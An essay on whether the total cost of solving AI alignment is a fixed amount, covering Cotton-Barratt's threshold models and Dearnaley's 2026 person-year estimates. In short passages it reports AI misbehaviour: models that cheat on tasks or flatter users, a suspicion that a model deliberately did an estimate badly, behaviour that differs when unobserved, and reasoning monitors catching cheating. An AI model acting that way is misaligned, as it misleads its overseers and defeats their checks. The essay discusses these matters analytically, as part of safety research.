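# Is the Total Cost of Solving AI Alignment a Fixed Quantity?

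## What the total cost would be the cost of

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise without being noticed. People who plan or fund that work would like to know how much of it there is to fund. In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, took questions from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing good with limited money and time. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment; AMA stands for "ask me anything".) One reader asked how many US dollars humanity will have spent on aligning AGI, over its whole history, if an aligned AGI exists one day.

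AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person can. Superintelligence means AI far more able than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that develops the Claude models, uses chess to explain why greater ability makes alignment harder. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's. People checking the work of a system more competent than any human expert would have the same difficulty as the novice.

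The questioner offered the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a comparison. By the questioner's figures, it cost $21–23 billion in 2018 dollars, of which about 3.7 percent, or $786 million, went to research and development. The person who replied was not sure they had a sensible answer. They thought a shortage of good people doing conceptual work was holding alignment back at the time. They expected money to matter a great deal later, but had no sense of how much to set aside for then, or even whether it would be more or less than everything Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, had to give.

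The hesitation seems fair, since even the yardstick has two values, one more than twenty-five times the other, depending on whether one counts the whole enterprise or only the research. Alignment has the same problem, because developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, both to make models behave better and to make them more useful to customers. Anthropic reports that safety researchers often debate whether inventing it "really" was safety research, and takes the view that it was. Anyone adding up the total cost of alignment first has to decide whether such work counts.

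Many estimates are in person-years rather than dollars. A person-year is one person's full-time work for one year, so ten people working full-time for six months supply five. The unit does not change with wages or inflation, which makes it useful for comparing projects in different centuries. But it leaves out computing costs, and a hundred people working for one year count the same as one person working for a hundred years.

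Someone who cannot name a figure can still describe their uncertainty with a probability distribution, which gives, for every amount, the probability that the cost is no greater than that amount. For example, a funder might believe there is a 25% chance that the cost is below $1 billion, a 50% chance that it is below $20 billion, and a 90% chance that it is below $500 billion. The median is then $20 billion, but the average could be much higher because a small chance of a very high cost raises it. A "point estimate" is the single figure, such as the median or the average, that the funder picks to represent the whole distribution.

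A funder with $20 billion can infer an even chance of paying for success only if C stays fixed while the funder acts. If the money also buys a faster schedule or a different approach, and either changes what success costs, the funder has used the wrong curve to estimate the odds.

### Well defined, fixed and known

An engineer cannot say what a bridge costs without knowing how long it must be and what it must carry. More information about steel prices would not help. A plank over a stream and a railway crossing over an estuary are both bridges, so there is no single cost to find until the bridge is specified.

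A cost is well defined if its description picks out one value, fixed if that value does not depend on our choices, and known if we can state it. Decision analysts test whether a quantity is well defined by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every measurable fact, past and future, but has no judgment. The quantity passes if the clairvoyant could state its value without asking a further question. "The cost of a bridge" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which bridge.

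These properties come apart in ways that are easy to miss:

- The price of a bridge that opened last year, with the final invoice in a locked drawer, is well defined and fixed, but you do not know it.
- A contractor's price list, with a figure for every span and load, gives you known costs. What you will pay is still not fixed, since you choose the row.
- The cost of the bridge that the town council will build next year is well defined, because the clairvoyant can look it up in next year's accounts. It is unknown, and it is not fixed either, because the council has yet to decide what to build.

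The 2019 question resembles the council's bridge. Once somebody has defined "AGI", "aligned" and "alignment spending", a clairvoyant could look up the answer. That makes a probability distribution over the answer meaningful, since a forecaster can be uncertain about other people's choices as well as about nature, but it doesn't make the number fixed.

Climate scientists have drawn similar distinctions. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, use "imprecision" for outcomes we do not know precisely but can assign probabilities robust enough to base decisions on. They use "indeterminacy" for quantities that have no precise value, such as a setting in a climate model that corresponds to nothing physical. "Ambiguity" falls between the two and covers cases where we cannot give probabilities. Smith (2021), in a set of lecture slides titled *Decision Making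 under Uncertainty*, gives the strength of gravity at The Hague as an example of imprecision, because a true value exists and a probability distribution describes the small error in our measurement well.

Smith and Stern argue that an expert who knows her own probability is poorly supported may rationally refuse to bet on it, though they acknowledge that some people think one can always put a probability on anything. A probability distribution over the cost of alignment can therefore go wrong in two separate ways. The cost may be well defined but our evidence too weak to support the probabilities, which more evidence would fix. Or the description of the cost may leave so much open that the probabilities aren't about any one quantity, which only a better description would fix.

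The cost of a bridge depends on its span and load, C = f(span, load), so we need both to calculate C. Calling the cost fixed means that f returns the same value for all inputs. Although this is plainly false for bridges, it is a substantive claim about alignment, and some planning models depend on it, including Owen Cotton-Barratt's, in which a problem is solved once spending reaches a threshold.

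### Spent, sufficient and still needed

Even with every input stated, "total cost" can mean three different amounts: what people had spent by the time they succeeded, the least that would have sufficed, or what is still needed from today. The 2019 questioner wanted the first, which is what "total cost" will mean from here on. A planner mostly cares about the third.

Suppose that bridge builders spend $10 million on foundations in ground that proves too soft, then move upstream and build the bridge there for another $20 million. They spend $30 million in total, but $20 million would have been enough if they had started upstream. When they abandon the first site, they still need $20 million, so subtracting the $10 million already spent from the minimum would wrongly suggest that they need only $10 million more. The amount spent so far plus the amount still needed is always at least the minimum,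 and equals it only if no money has been wasted. A funder who believes that alignment takes $20 billion, and sees that the field has spent $5 billion, therefore cannot conclude that it needs $15 billion more.

The amount spent on alignment cannot be strictly fixed, since anybody can raise it by wasting money. A claim that the cost is fixed must therefore be about sensible spending, which is close to the least that would be enough. With hindsight, the cheapest way to solve a research problem is to write down the solution, which might take one person a few months. To define a useful minimum, one has to assume that the researchers do not know the answer in advance, and specify how good their guesses are and how unlucky they may be. Bridge builders rarely face this problem, because they know roughly what a finished bridge looks like before they start.

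If nobody ever solves alignment, there is no amount spent by the time of success, only a running total of what people have spent so far. The least sufficient amount may still exist, as a fact about what would have worked. The amount still needed exists only while some route to success remains open. If alignment is impossible, no finite sum is enough and neither of these two amounts has a value. Anthropic takes that possibility seriously. Its 2023 statement places the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere from "very easy to impossible". In its most pessimistic case, safety is essentially unsolvable, so developers must not build very advanced systems. The statement adds that this case might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

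The questioner avoided this by starting from "given an aligned AGI", but that condition excludes worlds where alignment costs more than humanity will pay. Suppose alignment is equally likely to cost $10 billion or $1 trillion, and humanity will stop paying at $100 billion. Only the $10 billion world ever produces an aligned AGI, so the right answer to the question is $10 billion, even though the average requirement across the two worlds is $505 billion. A funder who used the answer to the 2019 question as a budget would have left out the cases in which that budget is too small.

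### Olah's scale

The best-known picture of how hard alignment might be is a graph posted by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, with five labels along a line: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (Michael Dickens, 2026) describes the graph as illustrating a range of views about aligning superintelligent AI. Apollo is the American program that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is a mathematical problem, framed by Stephen Cook in 1971, about whether a computer that can quickly check the solutions to a problem can always find one quickly too.

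Some readers take each label to name a kind of problem. Engineers made steam engines safe by building them, seeing some burst, and improving the next ones. Apollo was an enormous project that a government could speed up with money and staff. P versus NP seems to need a new idea, which hiring ten thousand more people would not obviously produce. Other readers take each label to name an amount of effort, however people spend it, so one could crudely relabel the axis in person-hours.

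What the axis measures matters a good deal to whether the cost is fixed. If it measures effort, a person's view on Olah's graph is a probability distribution over one unknown cost. If it measures kinds of problem, we can infer little from that view about how much to spend, and "impossible" means that no number of person-hours would be enough. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attaches person-years to the labels and finds that the effort reading stops working past Apollo, where the scale instead tracks the need for a new way of thinking.

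Dickens shows another way that equal effort can mislead. In his example, you have to build a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, with only steam pumps and simpler contraptions to learn from, and you die if you get it wrong. The task may need no more work than it did historically, but you can't learn from failures, which most of the historical work relied on. I think this supports the kind-of-problem reading, at least for superintelligence.

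### Four conditions

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, uses Olah's graph to set out his own view. He calls most current language models pretty well aligned. If alignment only required training away bad behavior that people can easily detect, he would place it in the trivial or steam-engine range. He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible, because people can review what today's models do but will not reliably be able to do so with systems smarter than themselves. The cost therefore seems to depend on the capability level of the system being aligned.

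The total cost may also depend on the training paradigm, the general way developers build and train AI at a given time. Hubinger gives only a 1–5 percent chance that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces catastrophic misalignment by itself. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25 percent chance that heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks would produce it. An example of such a task is running a business, where gaining money and influence helps a model succeed. He still considers that route the most worrying. Two systems with similar abilities but different training could therefore need quite different amounts of alignment work.

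The deadline is the date by which alignment must be solved, usually when the system in question arrives. It matters because a sum that is ample over thirty years may be useless over two. Hubinger favors handing much of the research to AI systems, but warns that they could take a while to solve the hard problems and that developers in a race might not have the time.

The remaining condition is the acceptable risk, the chance of catastrophic failure at which a system still counts as aligned well enough. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is useful here because, as Smith and Stern recount, a calculation before the first test gave a nonzero chance that the bomb would destroy the Earth's atmosphere. They class disagreement over how much risk is reasonable as a form of indeterminacy, since honest people differ and no measurement will settle it. One proposed measure of alignment's difficulty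 compares how many years humanity would need to build AGI if it waited until it was more than 95 percent confident of safety with how many it will take as things stand. The 95 percent threshold is a choice, and raising it to 99.9 percent would presumably lengthen the wait and increase the total cost.

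## Cotton-Barratt's model of one fixed cost

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt posted a model on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center, to compare work on problems whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The model includes none of the four conditions above. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), creating a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values, which overlaps with alignment.

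He gives each problem a threshold, D, measured in any unit of resources. Spending less than D solves none of the problem, and spending D or more solves all of it, so a graph of actual success against spending is a single step. The expected chance of success climbs gradually with spending only because nobody knows beforehand where the step is.

Cotton-Barratt intends the model for one-off problems, where finding the answer may take enormous effort the first time and none the second. Such problems differ from proofreading, where anyone who has timed a few pages can estimate the time for a 100,000-word book quite well. The first few parts of a research problem don't allow a similar estimate, because one remaining part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

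### The log-uniform box

The model needs a probability distribution for D to produce numbers. Cotton-Barratt considers people so unsure about D that, for any X, they would put no more than 30 percent on it lying between X and 10X. Their probability curve must be broad and fairly flat on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten takes up the same width. He therefore replaces it with a curve that is flat on that scale from the lowest plausible difficulty, x, to the highest, y, and zero elsewhere. This makes D "log-uniform", so it is as likely to lie between 2,000 and 4,000 as between 200,000 and 400,000.

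The formula for success follows from the widths. The whole box runs from log x to log y, so its width is log(y/x). People who have spent z have covered the part from log x to log z, which has width log(z/x). Their chance of having reached D is the fraction of the box that they have covered:

P(D ≤ z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels.

As an illustration, if x is 1,000 person-years and y is 1,000,000, the box spans three factors of ten. Reaching 10,000 person-years covers the first of them, so the probability of success by then is one third. Each doubling adds log 2 / log 1,000, or about 10 percentage points, although doubling from 200,000 to 400,000 takes a hundred times as much work as doubling from 2,000 to 4,000. The median is about 32,000 person-years and the average about 145,000. Even this box is slightly too narrow for Cotton-Barratt's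 30 percent test, since each factor of ten holds 33 percent of the probability.

The forum writer finm points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) that a wide box makes any one contribution unlikely to be decisive. Suppose that other people will put in 10,000 person-years of work and a funder can add 1,000. A funder with a point estimate of 10,500 would expect the extra work to solve the problem, and one with a point estimate of 100,000 would think it useless. With a box spanning three factors of ten, the extra work raises the chance of success by 1.4 percentage points. If the box spanned six, the increase would be 0.7 points.

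### Learning from failure

Now suppose that people have spent 10,000 person-years without success. If they would have recognized a solution, they know that D is above 10,000. They can cut off the left third of the box and scale up what remains until it adds up to one again. The new box runs from z to y, and its width in natural logarithms is ln(y/z). One further person-year covers a slice of width 1/z, so its chance of success is

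1/(z ln(y/z)) = 1/(10,000 × 4.605) ≈ 0.002%

or about one in 46,000. The same calculation at other levels of spending gives the following figures.

| Person-years spent | Chance of success by then, seen from the start | Chance that the next person-year succeeds, if none has yet | Average still needed, if none has succeeded yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.014% | 144,000 |
| 10,000 | 33% | 0.002% | 205,000 |
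| 100,000 | 67% | 0.0004% | 291,000 |
| 500,000 | 90% | 0.0003% | 221,000 |

In the last column, the average amount still needed rises by 61,000 person-years after 9,000 more person-years of work, because failing to solve the problem in that time rules out the easy cases. A planner who started with an average of 145,000 and subtracted the 10,000 already worked would expect to need 135,000 more, which is far too low. Subtraction fails here even though D is strictly fixed and nobody has wasted anything, unlike in the bridge example, where the builders had wasted money on soft ground.

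Cotton-Barratt points out that people usually learn more from their work than that it hasn't succeeded yet. Nobody thinks another $100 spent on fusion today will solve it today, because anyone in the field can see that the solution is not that close. The box is also a poor model when people already know something about the cost. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly work for 100,000 person-years, D cannot be higher than that, and much of the probability is at exactly 100,000.

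### Dropping the upper limit

The box needs a highest plausible difficulty, and somebody who knows nothing about a problem may have no idea what that is. Cotton-Barratt's other version starts from ignorance of scale. If we have no idea how large D is, the shape of our distribution should not depend on whether we count in person-years or person-hours. Only a power law has that property. Once people have spent z without success, it becomes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D is above some larger amount w is

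P(D > w) = (z/w)^α

The shape parameter α controls how quickly the probability falls at very high costs. In this version, each further unit of spending has a chance of success of α/z. The formula in the box has 1/ln(y/z) in place of α. Both formulas share the factor 1/z, and the other factor roughly measures how hard the problem is.

If we set α to about 0.22, the two versions agree after 10,000 fruitless person-years. The next 10,000 then have a 14 percent chance of success under the Pareto version and a 15 percent chance under the box. But by 1,000,000 person-years, success is certain under the box, while the chance of failure under the Pareto version is still 37 percent, and even after 100 million it is 14 percent. Under the Pareto version, the average cost is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, so a funder cannot budget for the average.

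Two people with the same evidence and almost the same view of the next few years can therefore disagree greatly about the total. Cotton-Barratt finds the width of the box easier to judge than α, which he hopes someone might estimate from a broad class of solved problems. But such a sample would leave out unsolved problems, so it would probably make high costs look rarer than they are.

Cotton-Barratt credits the Pareto idea to Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen. In *Predicting AGI* (2013), they used it to model how long it will be until researchers have a clear path to AGI, a point well before AGI itself. They compared reaching that point to a plane starting to taxi rather than taking off.

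### What a fixed D assumes

The box and the Pareto distribution differ only in what they imply about the likely size of D. Both depend on the same picture of the problem:

- Resources are interchangeable. A person-year counts the same whoever supplies it, whenever they work and whatever they work on.
- The solution arrives at a single moment. Spending 99 percent of D achieves nothing.
- People recognize the solution when they have it. Without this, a lack of visible success would not show that D is higher.
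- The problem has a solution, at some finite cost.
- D does not react to spending. Paying for more work, faster work or a different approach moves people along the curve but leaves the curve where it was.

The assumption that the problem can be solved is the easiest of these to relax. Cotton-Barratt's follow-up post, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), includes a probability p that people will eventually succeed. Suppose p is 80 percent and the cost of a solution, if there is one, lies in the box from 1,000 to 1,000,000 person-years. The chance of success by 10,000 person-years then drops from 33 to 27 percent. Failure up to that point is also evidence that the problem can't be solved, and it lowers p to 73 percent.

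The follow-up also assumes that one person's funding will not change how much others give in the future. This assumption concerns how soon everyone together reaches D, and it could hold or fail whether or not D is fixed.

### Luck and choice

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a fixed difficulty is a simplification, since resources differ and researchers may be lucky or unlucky. He believed allowing for this would not change our expectations much, and planned to examine it more carefully in a later post.

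He seems to be right about luck. Suppose luck either halves or doubles the work a problem takes, with equal odds. People with 10,000 person-years to spend then succeed if they are lucky and D is below 20,000, or if they are unlucky and D is below 5,000. Under the box, D has a 43 percent chance of being below 20,000 and a 23 percent chance of being below 5,000. The average is one third, the same as without luck. Only the edges of the box change, so that success becomes possible at 500 person-years and is not certain until 2 million.

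We can also drop the hidden threshold and assume that each person-year has the same small but unknown chance of success. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses distributions of this kind to forecast the arrival of AGI. If our uncertainty about the chance follows a gamma distribution, the chance of success in the next person-year after z failures is α/(b + z), where b is a constant. When z is much larger than b, this is nearly the same as the α/z of the Pareto version. An observer who sees only spending and failure could not tell a fixed D from a constant chance of success each person-year, and for most purposes would not need to.

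The model also works when resources differ, as long as someone other than the funder has already chosen the mix. If one expert does as much work as three beginners, we can count each expert as three beginners. But a funder usually chooses whom to hire, and that choice changes how many person-years the work takes.

A factor of two matters much more when it comes from the funder's decision than when it comes from luck. Suppose a funder could pay for 10,000 person-years at a steady pace, or for 20,000 on a shorter schedule. According to the box, the larger program has a 43 percent chance of success, compared with 33 percent for the smaller one. But if hurrying doubles the work required, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's efforts, the larger program's chance is also 33 percent, and the funder has paid twice as much for speed alone. A factor of two from luck made no difference to the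 odds because it did not depend on which program the funder picked.

People who study planning under uncertainty call this "decision-dependent uncertainty". Pantuso and Hewitt (2025) explain in *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* that the usual planning model has a single probability distribution, which stays the same whatever the planner does. They describe two ways in which decisions can matter to uncertainty. An oil company does not know how much gas a reservoir holds until it drills, so its decisions affect when it finds out but not how much gas there is. A manufacturer that decides which plants to run, and how hard, changes the probability of a shortfall. Pantuso and Hewitt handle cases like the manufacturer's by giving each group of decisions its own distribution.

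In Cotton-Barratt's model, D is a fixed amount, and spending reveals its size without changing it. His reason for thinking this simplification harmless covers luck and, with some care, uneven resources. It does not cover cases where D depends on the planner's choices, because then no single distribution describes what the planner faces. An outsider could still form a single distribution by guessing what the planner will do, but the planner could not use it to decide.

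The simplification also matters less for choosing between causes, which was Cotton-Barratt's purpose. The follow-up post estimates the value of fusion research from four inputs: $5 billion of annual spending, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from a solution, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is today. This gives $22 of benefit per dollar. Replacing 100 with 10,000 only halves the result, because the formula uses the logarithm of that ratio. Cotton-Barratt expects his modeling assumptions to introduce errors of perhaps a factor of two or three in most cases, which he can tolerate in a first comparison between fusion and a malaria vaccine, for example. A funder who has already chosen alignment, and is deciding how fast to go or which approach to back, may be choosing between options that differ by no more than that.

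### Proofs, ciphers and alignment

Mathematical proof is close to an ideal case, because mathematicians can tell a partial result from a full proof and the statement to prove does not change while people work on it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude had tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and had produced a partial result. The result passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. But person-years are a poor unit for the cost when an AI system does much of the work.

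A single factual question can fit the model just as well. Cotton-Barratt mentions breaking a cipher to read one message. The codebreakers know they have succeeded when the text is readable, and the message is the same no matter how many codebreakers work on it.

Alignment has some of these features. It is a research problem with no close precedent, estimates of its difficulty differ by several orders of magnitude, and early progress may be a poor guide to the work that remains. The model fits alignment least well in assuming that people will recognize success, because good behavior under observation does not establish how a system behaves when unobserved. If people have only an even chance of recognizing a solution once they have it, then after 10,000 person-years with no apparent success, there is a 20 percent chance that they have already solved the problem, and the model's update on failure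 is too pessimistic. It would be more dangerous for people to believe wrongly that they had succeeded and stop working before they reached D.

A single moment when alignment is solved is also hard to identify. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents and can safely get the main benefits from them, without having lost control. He contrasts this with stricter standards. "Safety at all scales" would extend to the most powerful agents possible, "fully competitive safety" would let careful developers keep up with extremely incautious ones, and "permanent safety" would rule out any later loss of control. Each standard would have its own D. One developer could meet Carlsmith's standard too late to stop a catastrophe that others had already set in motion.

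If alignment consists of many problems and solving each one has some value, no single threshold describes it. In another post in the series, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. After 200 units of resources they have solved 16, and after 1,000 they have solved 58. He suggests that the single threshold may be the better model when one discovery matters far more than any other. Whether alignment is like that is disputed.

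Success might also never become certain. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay on humanity's chances of a very good future, contains a model in which each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so no amount of effort guarantees it. Starting from even odds, reaching a 99.9 percent chance of success takes about 2.3 times as much effort as reaching 95 percent. This ratio is only illustrative because, according to the essay, real units of effort may differ greatly in how far they shift the odds. Such a problem has no D until somebody decides how much risk to accept.

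In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) moved from treating AI safety as one problem to treating it as two, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. He treated the difficulty of each as unknown. Using colleagues' median guesses for the inputs, he estimated that the direct effect of extra work was about three times as valuable on the early problem as on the late one. When he assumed instead that work today attracts more work later, extra work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable as on the early one. He cautioned that the assumption of logarithmic returns considerably influenced these results.

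The split also changes what researchers would be trying to produce. He suggests that if AI comes soon, they might assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem for that case, while if it comes later, they could have time for a more comprehensive solution. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how the "safety tax", the extra investment needed to make AI safe, might change as AI speeds up research.

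## A 2026 count in person-years

Cotton-Barratt's box needs a lowest and a highest plausible cost, and the 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years used above were only illustrations. On 11 March 2026, Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge, England, posted figures that could replace them. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* he assigns person-years to Olah's labels, estimates how much work has gone into alignment so far, and guesses how much of the job is done.

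Nearly all the person-year figures come from AI models, mostly versions of Claude. He asked them for Fermi estimates, which multiply a few plausible numbers to try to get the order of magnitude right.

| Problem | Period | Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Safety work only |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All the engineering |
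| P versus NP | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 | Work so far, without a solution |
| Alignment | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 | Safety and alignment work so far |

The steam engine estimate shows how rough these estimates are. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of its person-years, far more than the 500 to 1,200 for the physicists who developed thermodynamics. But the note beside the inspectors' figure gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, or 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The two figures agree only if the number of inspectors averaged about 220 to 440 over the whole period. Using the range calculated from the note, steam engine safety would have taken 25,000 to 77,000 person-years.

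Dearnaley compares alignment with each older field when it had received the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had a good safety valve, physicists had the first two laws of thermodynamics, and most of the detailed work lay ahead. Rocketry reached it around 1945, when V-2 missiles could fly 200 miles and explode. He judges that alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was at that point, but more advanced than rocketry was. He concludes that alignment is probably more work than steam engine safety and likely less than Apollo, unless it needs a new way of thinking that money cannot easily buy.

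### The total these figures imply

Dearnaley does not give a total for alignment. He does guess that the work is about 10 percent done, or perhaps 20 percent if one ignores the slow, detailed part that needs few new ideas. Dividing the lowest effort by the higher percentage, and the highest effort by the lower one, gives the widest range that his figures allow:

3,600 / 0.20 = 18,000 person-years

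27,000 / 0.10 = 270,000 person-years

His middle estimate of the work so far, 10,000 person-years, implies a total of 50,000 or 100,000. This fits his verdict fairly well, since the bottom of the range falls within the range for steam engine safety and the top is about a twelfth of Apollo's total.

The figure of 18,000 person-years covers only the part of the job that needs new ideas, because the 20 percent used to calculate it leaves out the detailed work. For the whole job, we should divide by 10 percent throughout, which gives 36,000 to 270,000 person-years. If researchers have done hardly any of the detailed work yet, the two percentages also imply that it makes up half of the total, because for every 10 person-years done so far, the whole job takes 100 and the part that needs new ideas takes 50. In steam engine safety, inspectors alone accounted for about two-thirds of the total.

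The range is also much too narrow for Cotton-Barratt's 30 percent test. A log-uniform distribution from 18,000 to 270,000 would put 85 percent of the probability in a single tenfold range.

### Safety work and engineering

For steam engines, Dearnaley counts only people whose main work was safety. He can do this because steam engines worked well for a long time while still exploding often, so making them safe was a fairly separate job. For rockets, he counts everything from the first theoretical work onward, except the Soviet program. He does so because separating safety from the rest of the engineering would be tricky, and because the scale has to be roughly logarithmic to be useful.

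Wanting a logarithmic scale is a poor reason to change the boundary, because it means choosing what to measure so that the labels come out well spaced. The Apollo figure is 110 to 250 times the figure for steam engine safety, and we cannot tell how much of that gap is due to the change of boundary. If, for example, 5 percent of the rocket work was safety work, the Apollo figure would fall to between 165,000 and 185,000 person-years. That is within the range implied for alignment, so "likely less than Apollo" would no longer follow.

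The alignment figure covers only safety work, so it can be compared with the steam engine figure but not with the Apollo one. A fair comparison with Apollo would have to count all the work people have put into building AI.

### Who is a safety researcher?

Dearnaley's main source for the size of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organizations and estimates the full-time staff at each. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess. He arrived at about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate.

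We can estimate the total person-years worked from a headcount if we know how quickly the field grew. McAleese finds that technical staff grew 21 percent a year. A field that has always grown at that rate and now employs 600 people has done about 600 × 1.21/0.21, or 3,500 person-years of work. Non-technical staff would add perhaps 2,000 to 4,000, depending on whether their numbers grew exponentially or linearly. The sum is close to the 5,000 to 7,500 that Claude estimated from the same data.

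Dearnaley wanted a broader count, so he included anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety, whether at a company, a university or a government institute. Each counts as that fraction of a person. He made six estimates with Claude and ChatGPT. The lowest was 3,500 to 7,900 person-years and the highest was 12,000 to 26,000. He could not find a clear reason for the difference, most of which came from how much each model scaled up McAleese's numbers, and he wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly. He then took the lowest and highest figures from all six estimates and added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research into how language models learn.

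The low end of the resulting range is hard to believe because the broad count starts at 3,600 and the narrow one at 5,000, and a broader definition cannot include fewer people than a narrow one. Starting the broad count at 5,000 would raise the lowest implied total from 18,000 to 25,000.

Counts of staff at the AI companies differ just as much. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He counted teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and said he could be missing many people who work on safety some of the time. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched public profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at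 those three companies and xAI. Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic. Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly, including people who do security work, temporary fellows and people who look for bugs in return for rewards. Anthropic replied that 119 "materially understates" the number, but did not give its own figure.

The estimates for past years are also uncertain. McAleese assumed that every organization had its present size from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere in 2015, but the model shows about 50. Another noticed that McAleese had revised the past estimates upward since 2022, and inferred that the latest count might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to adding more organizations and partly to the change in method. The possible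 undercount of the present matters more than the possible overcount of the past, because at 21 percent annual growth the last five years contain about 60 percent of all the work ever done.

### One method with two products

Better records could show how many people at Anthropic work on safety, but even perfect records would not settle how much of the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback to count as safety work, because the technique makes models both safer and more useful.

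Accountants call the cost of a process that yields two products a "joint cost". A sheep farmer who sells both wool and meat knows what the feed cost, but no fact about the farm determines how much of that cost was for the wool.

Suppose a company spends 100 person-years on learning from human feedback. It would have spent 80 if it had cared only about making the model useful, and 70 if it had cared only about safety. One could attribute 20 person-years to safety, because that is all it added to a project the company wanted anyway. One could also attribute 70, because safety alone would have taken that much. Splitting the savings from doing both at once equally gives 45. Even with perfect information, the amount of work due to safety is not well defined until somebody chooses one of these rules.

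Dearnaley describes work on this kind of training as "capabilities-and-safety rolled into one", where "capabilities" usually means what a model can do. He notes that many of the people who do it are officially capabilities researchers. He doesn't count anyone who spends less than a quarter of their time on safety, so a thousand engineers who each spent a fifth of their time on it would add nothing to his total. Together they would do 200 person-years of safety work every year, a third as much as McAleese's whole technical field.

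A funder deciding what to pay for has reason to prefer the lowest figure, 20, since the company will pay for the rest. But that figure depends on what the company would have done anyway, which depends in turn on what its customers want. Almost nobody likes a model that flatters them or cheats on its tasks. Dearnaley infers that safety researchers may not need to make such faults their top priority, though he also thinks a dangerously misaligned AI, if one appears, will probably result from a mistake during reinforcement learning. If customers stopped minding those faults, the cost to safety funders would rise even though alignment would be no harder.

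People may also change how they classify a method over time. Around 2021, alignment researchers at EleutherAI learned that language models solve harder problems if told to write out their reasoning step by step. They decided that this would help capabilities more than safety and kept quiet about it. Since then, safety researchers have used the written reasoning to catch models misbehaving. In one study that Dearnaley cites, a monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95 percent of attempts to cheat on tasks, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent. Anyone adding up the cost of alignment in 2021 would probably have left out the discovery of step-by-step reasoning.

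### Ten percent of what?

An estimate that alignment is 10 percent done depends on what counts as finished. For Dearnaley, the work is finished when people can get past most of the risk of extinction or great suffering from early superintelligence. He explicitly assumes that this superintelligence will be a language model, or something that can consult one, and that people will have aligned it well enough to trust it to work out human values for itself. Under a stricter standard, such as Carlsmith's "safety at all scales", the same work would presumably be a smaller percentage of the total.

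The percentage also depends on whether we measure ideas or hours. By 1870 people had many of the main ideas for making steam engines safe but had done only 12 to 24 percent of the work. Dearnaley expects alignment to have a similar long stretch near the end, when researchers know what to do but are still reducing the chance of failure. His 10 percent is a share of the work, including that stretch.

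Estimating what share of the work is done requires some idea of the total, so dividing by 10 percent mostly reproduces the guess about the total that went into the estimate. Dearnaley calls the 10 percent figure a gut feeling and says he wishes he could offer more.

He does support it with a long survey of recent progress. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general, and by June several teams had explained why and found ways to reverse it. He also argues that some older worries have gone away, such as the fear that an AI would not understand human values. Language models answer questions about those values very well, though they might still not care about them. Progress like this is good evidence that the figure is above zero, but weaker evidence about how much remains.

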